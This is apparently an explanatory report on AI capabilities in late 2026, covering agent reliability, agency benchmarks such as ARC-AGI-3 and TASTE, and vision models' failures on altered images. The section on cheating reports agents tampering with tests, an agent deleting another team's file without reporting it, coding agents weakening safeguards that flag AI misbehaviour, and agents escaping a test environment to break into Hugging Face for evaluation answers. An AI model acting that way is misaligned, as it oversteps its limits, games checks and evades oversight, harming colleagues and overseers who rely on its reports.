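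This was a small experiment with a model from February 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. But the problem it revealed doesn't depend on the model. A test checks the behaviour its author thought of, while a maintainer also has to consider whether other people will be able to understand and change the code next year.

As part of its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, work that only people could judge. Its researchers scored the designs, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did better, reaching a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

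Human judgement is slow, and reasonable reviewers can disagree about what is good enough. Some may also hold an agent to a higher standard than they would a human colleague. A fair comparison would have reviewers score work by people and agents without knowing which was which.

### Cheating and the cost of checking

Someone who delegates a task has to know whether it succeeded. This is harder if the agent may have cheated, for example by tampering with the test that scores its work, and many employers won't review suspicious runs the way METR does.

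On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant repeated five times. These are some of the rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

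| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, covering both reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

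The rates may not carry over to other work, because 25 scenarios can't represent every job and some jobs offer fewer opportunities to cheat. The ranking is more informative, since every model faced the same scenarios. It shows that capable agents don't have to cheat often. But even at 0.8%, or one run in 125, a team that starts several hundred runs a day can expect cheating in a few of them.

Agents have also behaved this way outside Gray Swan's tests. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

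Agents' work also needs checking for honest mistakes. OpenAI released its large collection of mathematical results on 6 October. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The Rundown AI also reports that the company revised another fourteen.

Whether delegating a task to an agent is worthwhile depends largely on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a failed attempt is worthless. Delegating the task saves an average of 3 × 0.46 = 1.4 hours before checking. If checking takes 15 minutes, delegation still saves more than an hour. If it takes an hour and a half, doing the task alone would be faster on average. This may be why agents that fail more than half the time are popular for troubleshooting,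 where a researcher can quickly see whether the experiment now runs.

### Why jobs are harder than tests

Real tasks have requirements that nobody writes down. Whoever gave the instruction to free up space in the build cache presumably saw no need to add "but leave the files other teams are using", because a colleague would have taken that for granted. METR states the success criteria for its tasks clearly so that the test is fair to both people and agents. An agent can therefore do well on them without being good at inferring unstated requirements.

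Missing context probably matters even more. It affects the measurements as well as the work, because METR times people who are new to a project, whereas an employer would compare the agent with experienced staff. In METR's original 2025 study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix a small set of issues in METR's own code.

This could explain much of Naam's gap. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, a task it rates at 12 minutes might take a newcomer 1 to 3.5 hours. That range overlaps with the 2.5 to 5 hours that METR's results suggest for an 80% horizon. The calculation depends on a small sample and on an assumption about OpenAI's estimates, which the September report describes only as the time "a human would take". If they already refer to a newcomer, the models really are much worse at OpenAI's work than at METR's tasks.

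If an agent lacks an experienced employee's knowledge and fails half the time at a job the employee could do in two hours, the employer is still left with unfinished work, regardless of the difference in units. But that difference does affect what would help. Better notes, access to past discussions and a longer memory could supply some of the missing context, even if the model got no better at programming.

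Models have a harder time producing quality that tests don't capture, because such quality is also hard to reward in training. Their improvement on METR's evaluation-design task shows that they can get better at such work. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

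## How much agency do frontier models have?

By late 2026, frontier models could work out the aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions, often in fewer moves than a typical person needed. They were still much worse than experts at judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Some products now let models start work that nobody requested, but there is little evidence about how well the models choose that work, or whether they can tell when a goal has stopped being worthwhile.

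### Five parts of agency

Agency includes several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. The agent that fixes a company's invoices could need all of them:

| Part of agency | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working out an unstated goal | Realising that "tidy up the invoices" means correcting the dates, not deleting old invoices | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Exploring | Entering test orders to learn how an unfamiliar program behaves | ARC-AGI-3 |
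| Judging what is worth doing | Recognising that lost orders matter more than a wrong month | METR's judgement tasks, TASTE |
| Taking the initiative | Reporting the lost orders although nobody asked about them | Personal agents |
| Revising a goal | Dropping the repair on learning that the company will retire the program | Very little |

### How much autonomy products have

Feng and colleagues' scale grades an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to the user. These are its five levels, with rough examples from late 2026:

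| User's role | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs each step | A chatbot that rewrites a paragraph on request |
| Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together | A coding assistant that edits a file alongside a programmer |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks about the user's preferences | A research tool that asks about scope, then writes a report |
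| Approver | The agent works alone but needs consent for risky steps | Claude Code, set to ask before it runs certain commands |
| Observer | The user can only watch or stop the agent | A coding agent left overnight with every permission |

Most products can run at several levels. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can buy things through a user's accounts, would be at the approver level if the user had to confirm each purchase, and at the observer level otherwise. The level also depends on how people use the agent. OpenAI's researchers often stepped in even during tasks that succeeded, so much of that work was probably closer to the consultant level.

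The highest level is no evidence of agency, since the agent that worked all night on the invoice bug would also be there.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. François Chollet designed it, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released it in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It has to find out what the keys do, which object it controls and what counts as winning.

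In an invented example, one key moves a blue square, and touching a grey tile rotates a shape at the edge of the screen. A player might guess that this shape has to match another one near the exit, count the rotations needed, and plan a route that crosses the tile that many times. If the level ends, the guess was right. Later levels combine this rule with new ones.

The foundation tried to limit how much outside knowledge or luck would help. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects such as flowers, and rely only on basic ideas such as symmetry, gravity and the persistence of objects. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions. They also used random play to find and remove levels that an agent could win by accident, with a threshold of one success in 10,000 attempts, although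 they allowed some luck on the easy opening levels. Only 25 games are public, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private.

The score for each completed level is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median for the people who finished that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is 4%. Agents can earn a limited bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths.

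A total score therefore mixes how far an agent got with how efficiently it played. An agent that matched the baseline on the first four levels but never finished the fifth would get 67%, while one that finished all five but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would get 25%.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means people collectively. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two of them finished it, although six or more finished many of the games. A typical person probably couldn't complete all 135. The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck, so a model that matched it on every level would be doing better than a typical person.

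### From under 1% to 100% in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose extremely quickly. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Date of report | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
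| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to track the game and plan its moves. This efficiency is measured only in actions, because reasoning doesn't count towards the score. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The designers intended each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes.

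The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts it when it gets long. In the standard setup, reducing Astra's reasoning effort from the maximum to medium cut its score from 62.7% to 38.6%. With the adapter, the same change made almost no difference (98.6% and 98.4%). A plausible explanation is that Astra wrote worse notes when it reasoned less, and the adapter made good notes unnecessary.

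OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scaffold too much credit for Astra's near-perfect result. The adapter stores the model's own reasoning and contains no hints about the games, so the model still has to discover the rules and the aim. The standard score is still informative, though, because a person who plays these games remembers the reasoning behind the last move, and an agent that depends on its own notes has to judge what will matter later.

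Good exploration doesn't seem to require a frontier model or special training in how to explore. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model and run on one graphics processor without internet access. The agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files. Its human designer supplied much of this procedure, though. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition, which uses a different set of games, so the score isn't comparable with those in the table.

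There is some dispute about what made the games hard for earlier models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. If so, low scores reflected difficulty reading a grid of numbers more than a lack of agency. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a scaffold that researchers had engineered for such games, so it must have been able to read that grid. On another game it scored 0% with and without the same scaffold, so perception could still have been the problem there.

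Training on similar tasks may have contributed to the rise. The foundation believes that frontier models had effectively trained on puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. One sign was that Gemini 3 used the tests' correct colour for each number although the prompt didn't mention colours. A developer could similarly generate a huge number of games with hidden rules and train a model on them. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, but they are still short games on a coloured grid. An agent that had practised on thousands of such games would need much less exploration than a person seeing one for the first time.

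Gary Marcus called Astra's result impressive but no proof of AGI, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he predicted plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The early evidence mostly supports him. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when doing the organisation's own work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users complained of faults in GPT-6.2 Astra even as it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

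### Finding a goal and choosing one

The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, along with exploration, modelling, and planning and execution. It defines goal-setting as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. The games test only part of this, because the prompt in the foundation's standard setup begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent still has to discover what winning consists of in each game.

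In each ARC-AGI-3 game, a designer has already chosen the goal, and the level ends when the agent reaches it. An agent can therefore test a guess and find out within minutes whether it was right. Someone deciding which of two research projects to fund gets no such signal, or gets it years later. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that models can infer a hidden goal and explore efficiently, at least in simple worlds, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can judge which goals are worth having.

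### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America reports that models had to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and that they scored the arguments worse than people did. METR had set a similar argument task in its September tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, based partly on a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (METR, 2026). It used the dataset again for Claude Opus 5.5, and says it comes from a paper on rated conceptual arguments. The November task was probably based on the same material.

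Reports of the design task appear to conflict. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found no design useful, yet that the newest models were "borderline above the bar". Faisal wrote in his November article on METR's update that no model had cleared the bar on work that calls for judgement.

These statements can all be true if being useful is a higher standard than reaching the bar. The best designs may have been competent enough for METR to take seriously, but not good enough for anyone to want to run them. People could also disagree about whether a model rated "borderline" has passed. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so this is only the most likely reading.

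On this reading, models improved a great deal in a year but still produced no design that METR found useful. Both facts matter for forecasts, because the rating alone may suggest that models can already do this part of a researcher's job, while the lack of useful designs hides the improvement. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest model it had tested by November, could fully automate AI research and development.

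Scoring arguments and designing evaluations require different skills, and a person may recognise a good idea without being able to think of one. If models could reliably recognise good ideas, their weakness at producing them would matter less, because a model could generate hundreds of ideas with little compute and pick out the best.

### TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

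Suppose that each of 100 pairs contains one good project and one bad one, and that the experts' labels are right. Random choices would fund 50 good projects, the best model's choices would fund 60, and people's choices would fund 77. The model would improve on guessing by a little over a third as much as people would. The right answers are also not obvious, since people disagreed with the labels on nearly a quarter of pairs.

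With only 92 pairs, these results are imprecise. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is at the edge of that range, and the best of several models is more likely to have been lucky than any single one, so it is doubtful that the August models had any real skill at this task. The gap between these models and people is much easier to distinguish from chance.

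In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models and found no improvement (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck, but a score far below it would mean that the model consistently preferred proposals experts disliked, such as those that sound more ambitious.

The TASTE result is compatible with the improvement METR saw in evaluation design, despite the apparent contradiction, because the tasks differ. A model can improve a design by making it clearer and fixing obvious faults, which it has practiced a lot in other kinds of writing. Two finished research proposals may be equally clear and free of obvious faults, so the choice between them depends on a guess about which would teach the field more. Experts' preferences in AI safety may also be partly a matter of fashion,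 in which case a low score would be less of a failing.

### Acting without a request

An agent can act unprompted only if its scaffold calls the model at set times or when something happens, such as an email arriving. The model then receives the new information along with what the scaffold has stored about the user, and outputs either an action or a decision to do nothing.

OpenAI's Dots are the clearest example of agency among current products. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, without being asked. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

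Suppose an airline emails a user that their flight has been cancelled. A proactive agent might find another flight that arrives in time for a meeting in the user's calendar and offer to book it. The agent has taken initiative, since nobody asked for a new flight, but the goal of getting to the meeting was the user's. To take initiative in a stronger sense, the agent would have to question that goal, for example by suggesting that the meeting isn't worth the trip.

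It is easy to make an agent act more often but hard to make it act at the right times. An agent that sends one excellent reminder a month and one that buys something every hour both act unprompted, so a fair test would have users rate everything the agent did and would also count the opportunities it missed. The number of users can't replace such a test, because people may value an agent mainly for the work they ask it to do.

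Open-ended requests fall between following instructions and acting unprompted. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the academic Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could, to start a profitable business, and to do original academic research. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI. Such requests test judgement better than a request to fix a bug, because the model has to choose the project. However, these are one person's trials, with no comparison to what a capable human would have done, and Mollick chose the overall aim each time.

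### Persistence and changes of course

In several incidents in 2026, models pursued the tasks people had given them well beyond the bounds those people intended. They overcame obstacles and took steps that nobody had suggested, but they chose those steps to serve goals that somebody else had set. This behaviour is not clear evidence of agency, because the models found new ways to reach a goal without questioning the goal itself.

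Choosing goals would look more like dropping the invoice repair to work on the lost orders. Going too far is often evidence of poor judgement about goals, since an agent that understood what the person really wanted would have stopped. A very persistent agent can have very little agency in this sense, and one that gives up easily may have no more.

There is little evidence on how models revise their goals. They can revise their guesses about a goal, as Frieder's agent does when it rules out a theory of how to win a game, and as the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem did when they corrected false statements they had set out to prove. In both cases the larger goal stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did give up its larger goal when it abandoned its simulated vending business, but because of a false belief about a delivery. None of these agents correctly concluded that its assignment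 was no longer worth doing.

### Why models don't show more agency

Some of these gaps may exist because models lack an ability, others because training rewards only results that a program can check, and others because developers deliberately leave decisions to people. These explanations overlap, since training determines much of what a model can do, and the right one probably varies across the parts of agency.

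Design is a good explanation for the lack of initiative. A chatbot waits for a message because its developer built it to wait, and products such as Dots became proactive when a developer chose to make them so. Developers have reasons to be cautious, since an unwanted purchase costs the user money and an employer may not want an agent to change its own assignment. But these restrictions look temporary. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher, and a September article on the company's plans for self-improving AI (Fortune, 2026) mentions systems that set their own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

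The way the models were designed is a poor explanation for their results on judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton asked the models to choose between two proposals, and METR asked them to design evaluations. Nothing prevented the models from giving good answers. At most, training a model to be agreeable might make it reluctant to criticise a proposal, but forcing it to choose should reduce that effect.

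The training explanation fits the pattern better. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that developers can automate a field when a model already knows enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether it was right. Progress in programming and mathematics fits this claim. ARC-AGI-3 also fits it, despite the foundation's intentions, because a player finds out immediately whether it has won, while no such feedback exists for research taste.

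Epoch AI looked for recent accelerations in AI progress and found none on a version of the machine-learning test WeirdML in which models have no external tools. It suggests that this is because developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on that kind of setup. It warns, however, that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

The main difficulty for the training explanation is METR's design task, on which models improved without any program to check the results. Developers may have rewarded such work in other ways, perhaps with human ratings or grades from another model. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to it. Either would make the lack of automatic checks less of an obstacle than it seems.

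According to the inability explanation, models lack something deeper that more training of the same kind wouldn't supply. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models' reasoning is tied to what they know in a way that human reasoning is not. Within six months of the test's release, a model had beaten the human baseline, which is a reason to distrust confident claims about what models can't do. A narrower version of this explanation is more plausible. People develop research taste partly by watching their own projects succeed or fail over many years, and a model without lasting memory doesn't have that experience. It can read about other people's projects, but published papers leave out most of the failures.

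On present evidence, frontier models probably lack initiative mostly by design and show poor judgement mostly because they lack ability. It is still unclear whether that lack of ability comes from the choice of training tasks or from something harder to fix.

### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could test whether an agent's limited agency comes from design or inability by giving it assignments that become pointless halfway through, for example because another team has already finished the same work. Some runs would use the developer's normal instructions, and others would explicitly permit the agent to drop or replace the assignment. If the agent stopped at the right point only when it had permission, design would be the better explanation. If it carried on even with permission, or noticed the problem but proposed something useless, the cause would be inability. Some assignments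 would have to stay worthwhile throughout, because otherwise an agent that abandoned everything would get a perfect score.

To find out whether a lack of training is the obstacle, developers could also reward a model for matching experts' judgements of proposals in several fields, then test it in a field they had left out. Success in the new field would suggest that models had merely lacked the right practice. If the model improved only in the fields it trained on, it would probably have learned those experts' preferences rather than how to judge a proposal. Continued failure in the training fields would be the best evidence of a deeper inability.

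Both experiments would need more data than TASTE provides. A test needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. Project results would also be better labels than opinions. Researchers could collect proposals from before a model's training data ends, wait for the projects to finish, and ask the model which ones succeeded. This would take years, whereas a win in a game is known immediately, and it would cover only projects that funders thought worth trying.

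The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is meant to require models to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. If a program can still check every answer, developers will be able to train models on similar problems, and a high score might not mean that a model can choose well when nobody yet knows the right answer.

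## Why do models miss changes to familiar objects in images?

Vision-language models often describe a familiar object as it usually looks, even when the picture clearly shows something different. In 2025, leading models shown animals with an extra leg counted the legs correctly only about 2% of the time. Some newer models do much better on such pictures, but others have hardly improved. The main cause seems to be that strong expectations outweigh visual information the model already has, though weak perception probably contributes too.

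### From a picture to an answer

Many vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Software first cuts the image into small square patches. For example, a 384 × 384 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what is in and around the patch. The projector, a smaller network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words.

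The language model then processes the picture's vectors together with the question and produces an answer. A mechanism called attention determines how much weight each patch and word gets at every step.

Detail can disappear at each stage. Shrinking a large picture to fit the encoder removes fine lines. A bird's leg may be narrower than a patch, so a single vector has to represent both the leg and the grass behind it. The projector may lose some of what the encoder captured, and attention may give the important patches little weight.

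A model's expectations about familiar objects come mostly from training. It learns from both text and photographs to associate dogs with four legs, and this association and the picture both influence its answer.

### One puma, from image to wrong answer

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known test of this problem. One of its pictures shows a puma with five legs, and the question is "How many legs does this animal have?"

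The encoder produces vectors for the puma's head, its fur and each of its legs, which together clearly identify the animal. The fifth leg affects only a few of the vectors, and each of those is similar to the vector for any other leg. The language model has to combine the leg vectors into a count, while everything else in the picture suggests an ordinary puma with four legs.

A system that weighed the two sources perfectly would follow Bayes' rule:

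P(five | image) / P(four | image) = [P(image | five) / P(image | four)] × [P(five) / P(four)]

Suppose a model's expectations favour four legs by 10,000 to 1, and the visual evidence it extracts from a picture favours five by 100 to 1. The combined odds still favour four by 100 to 1. The numbers are invented, and models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it shows that either weak visual evidence or an excessively strong expectation could produce the error. Answering "four" would be sensible if the photograph were blurred, but five separate legs in a clear photograph should outweigh almost any expectation.

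Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "four" for every five-legged mammal in the test.

### How the test worked

To make the animal pictures, Vo and colleagues had an image generator draw a side view of each animal and then add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. They also used image generators to alter the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, and wrote programs to draw the flags, boards and other abstract pictures. The test includes each picture at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

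These are the average results for five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Gave the expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | Altered stripes, curves, points or circles | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
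| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the true answer | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |
| **Average** | | **17%** | **76%** |

The average slightly overstates the models' accuracy, because half of the optical illusions are unaltered. Accuracy on the altered illusions was 24%, and counting only those would lower the overall average to about 13%.

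All five models scored 100% on a separate set of 66 unaltered pictures. This shows that they knew the subjects, but not that they could count, because a model that knows a Go board has 19 lines each way can give the right answer without counting them. Counting 20 closely spaced lines is tedious even for a person, so some of the failures on altered boards may be ordinary miscounts.

Animals are a fairer test because there is so little to count. The models also did badly on yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", which didn't require them to give a number. Across all the subjects, they answered correctly for only 25% of altered pictures, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

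### Recognising the subject makes the mistake more likely

When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered pictures, leaving mainly the legs in pictures of animals, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. The share of answers that wrongly matched the familiar version of the object fell by 41 percentage points, about twice the rise in accuracy, so roughly half of the answers that no longer matched it were still wrong.

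A milder version of the experiment had a smaller effect. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points across 16 models. The blurring may have helped less because it often left the subject recognisable, since a sharp leg or feather can be enough to identify a bird.

The subject's name matters less than its appearance. When Alzahrani and colleagues asked about "this animal" instead of "this parrot", accuracy hardly changed. In Vo and colleagues' test, printing the subject's name above the picture reduced accuracy by only 4.5 points.

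Prompting the models to look more carefully barely helped. Asking them to double-check their answers raised average accuracy by 2.7 points, and telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the picture raised it by 1.9. For the animals, Vo and colleagues also told the models to locate each leg before counting, which added less than one point.

Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave their most common answer 93% of the time, so they weren't guessing. They reported an average confidence of 91%, but their accuracy was 18%.

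### How much of the gap remains in 2026

Older tests of simple vision are now much less difficult. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on very simple tasks with shapes and lines, and Vo and colleagues give its reported accuracy as 58%. In results published with ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a family of models whose *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) appeared in June, the best model scored 98.6% on that test. Scores on Vo and colleagues' pictures were far more uneven:

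| Model | Simple shapes (2024 test) | Ordinary counting (CountBench) | Vo and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 98.6% | 95.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 97.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.2% | 91.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.2% | 90.3% | 21.4% |

Seed2.0 Pro closed almost three quarters of the gap between the 2025 average of 17% and a perfect score, while Claude Opus 4.5 closed about a twentieth. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues had measured at 31%. All four models were good at ordinary counting, so an inability to count can't explain most of the differences between them.

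Seed2.0 Pro's score may partly reflect training on the test pictures, which Vo and colleagues made public in 2025. A test with new pictures is better evidence of whether the problem has gone away.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested how well 16 models count, using 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one altered, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Most of the counts were small. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, and in 77% of the mistakes on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, got 64.6% of the altered ones right.

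The models had reasoning switched off in this comparison, so the scores probably understate what they can do. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. They didn't report the same comparison for the study's two closed models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This matters in practice because real dogs are far more likely to be missing a leg than to have an extra one.

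Edited pictures look artificial, which could confuse a model in other ways, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) uses rare but real scenes, with questions whose common-sense answer is wrong. For example, a model that has learned that swans are white may give the wrong color for a black swan. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, scored 44.6%.

The scores above come from models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% on Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, but that benchmark tests ordinary counting. Sonnet 5's results show that such a score is weak evidence of how a model will do on altered pictures.

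### People make the same mistake when rushed

Vo and colleagues showed their animal pictures to 78 people for between a fifth of a second and two seconds:

| Viewing time | Correct on altered pictures | Gave the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

At the shortest viewing time, about two thirds of people's wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. People evidently fill in what they don't have time to see with what they expect. Khoja and Hiscott compared the vision of older models to a glance long enough to recognise an object but not to count its parts. The comparison fits the type of mistake but not how common it was, since the 2025 models were right only 2% of the time, with the whole picture available and no time limit.

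People in Alzahrani and colleagues' study scored 97.5% on altered pictures and 98.9% on ordinary ones. Each answer was the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a screening test, so these figures overstate how well one person would do, but they do show that the pictures are clear.

### Weak perception, strong expectations or training?

A model could miss the puma's fifth leg because its encoder never captured the leg, because its learned association of pumas with four legs outweighed what the encoder captured, or because training rewarded likely answers over answers that matched the image. More than one of these explanations could be true, since the first two describe a failure inside the model and the third describes how training produced it.

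**Weak perception.** Vo and colleagues tested the encoder of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, on its own. They used linear probing, which meant training a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the encoder's output. If the classifier succeeds, that output must contain information that separates the two groups.

The classifier was right 95% of the time before the projector, 91% after it, and 89% at the last layer of the language model. Most of the information therefore reached the last layer, but the complete model nearly always answered "four", so it was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

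This is strong evidence against the idea that the encoder misses the extra leg, but an image generator added the fifth legs, and editing can leave subtle traces that a classifier might learn instead. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which studies whether examples in the prompt reduce these errors, passes ordinary pictures through the image generator as well, so that edited and ordinary pictures have a similar origin. The same precaution would help here.

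Vo and colleagues also asked the model to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task where expectations should hardly matter. It was right only 66% of the time, although a classifier could do this almost perfectly from the encoder's output. So the language model, which was very small, had trouble using the visual information in that output.

Other evidence suggests that perception limits models in some tasks. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged the grid puzzles of an earlier ARC-AGI test without changing their logic. Models did much worse on the enlarged versions, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

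A high share of the wrong answers give the usual number, which is the simplest evidence that strong expectations cause the mistakes. If models merely counted badly, their wrong answers would vary more.

Vo and colleagues also tried to weaken the expectation directly. They gave two models worked examples of four-legged and five-legged animals, with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. Some of this gain may have been guesswork, because a model that added one to the usual number would always have been right.

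The hint reduced o4-mini's expected wrong answers from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only to 8% because it now gave a different wrong number for most pictures. This suggests that expectations are not the only reason the model miscounts.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the parts to be counted was 35% higher when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. When they increased the weight of those parts in 14 open models, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average, which is evidence that attention affects the answer. But the gain was small, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so too little attention can explain only part of the problem.

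A model's expectations about an object don't always override what the image shows. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how small open models handle pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. It analyses only cases where the model names the visible colour when asked about the picture and the normal colour when asked what such things usually look like. These cases show that a model can distinguish what is visible from what is typical, at least for colour.

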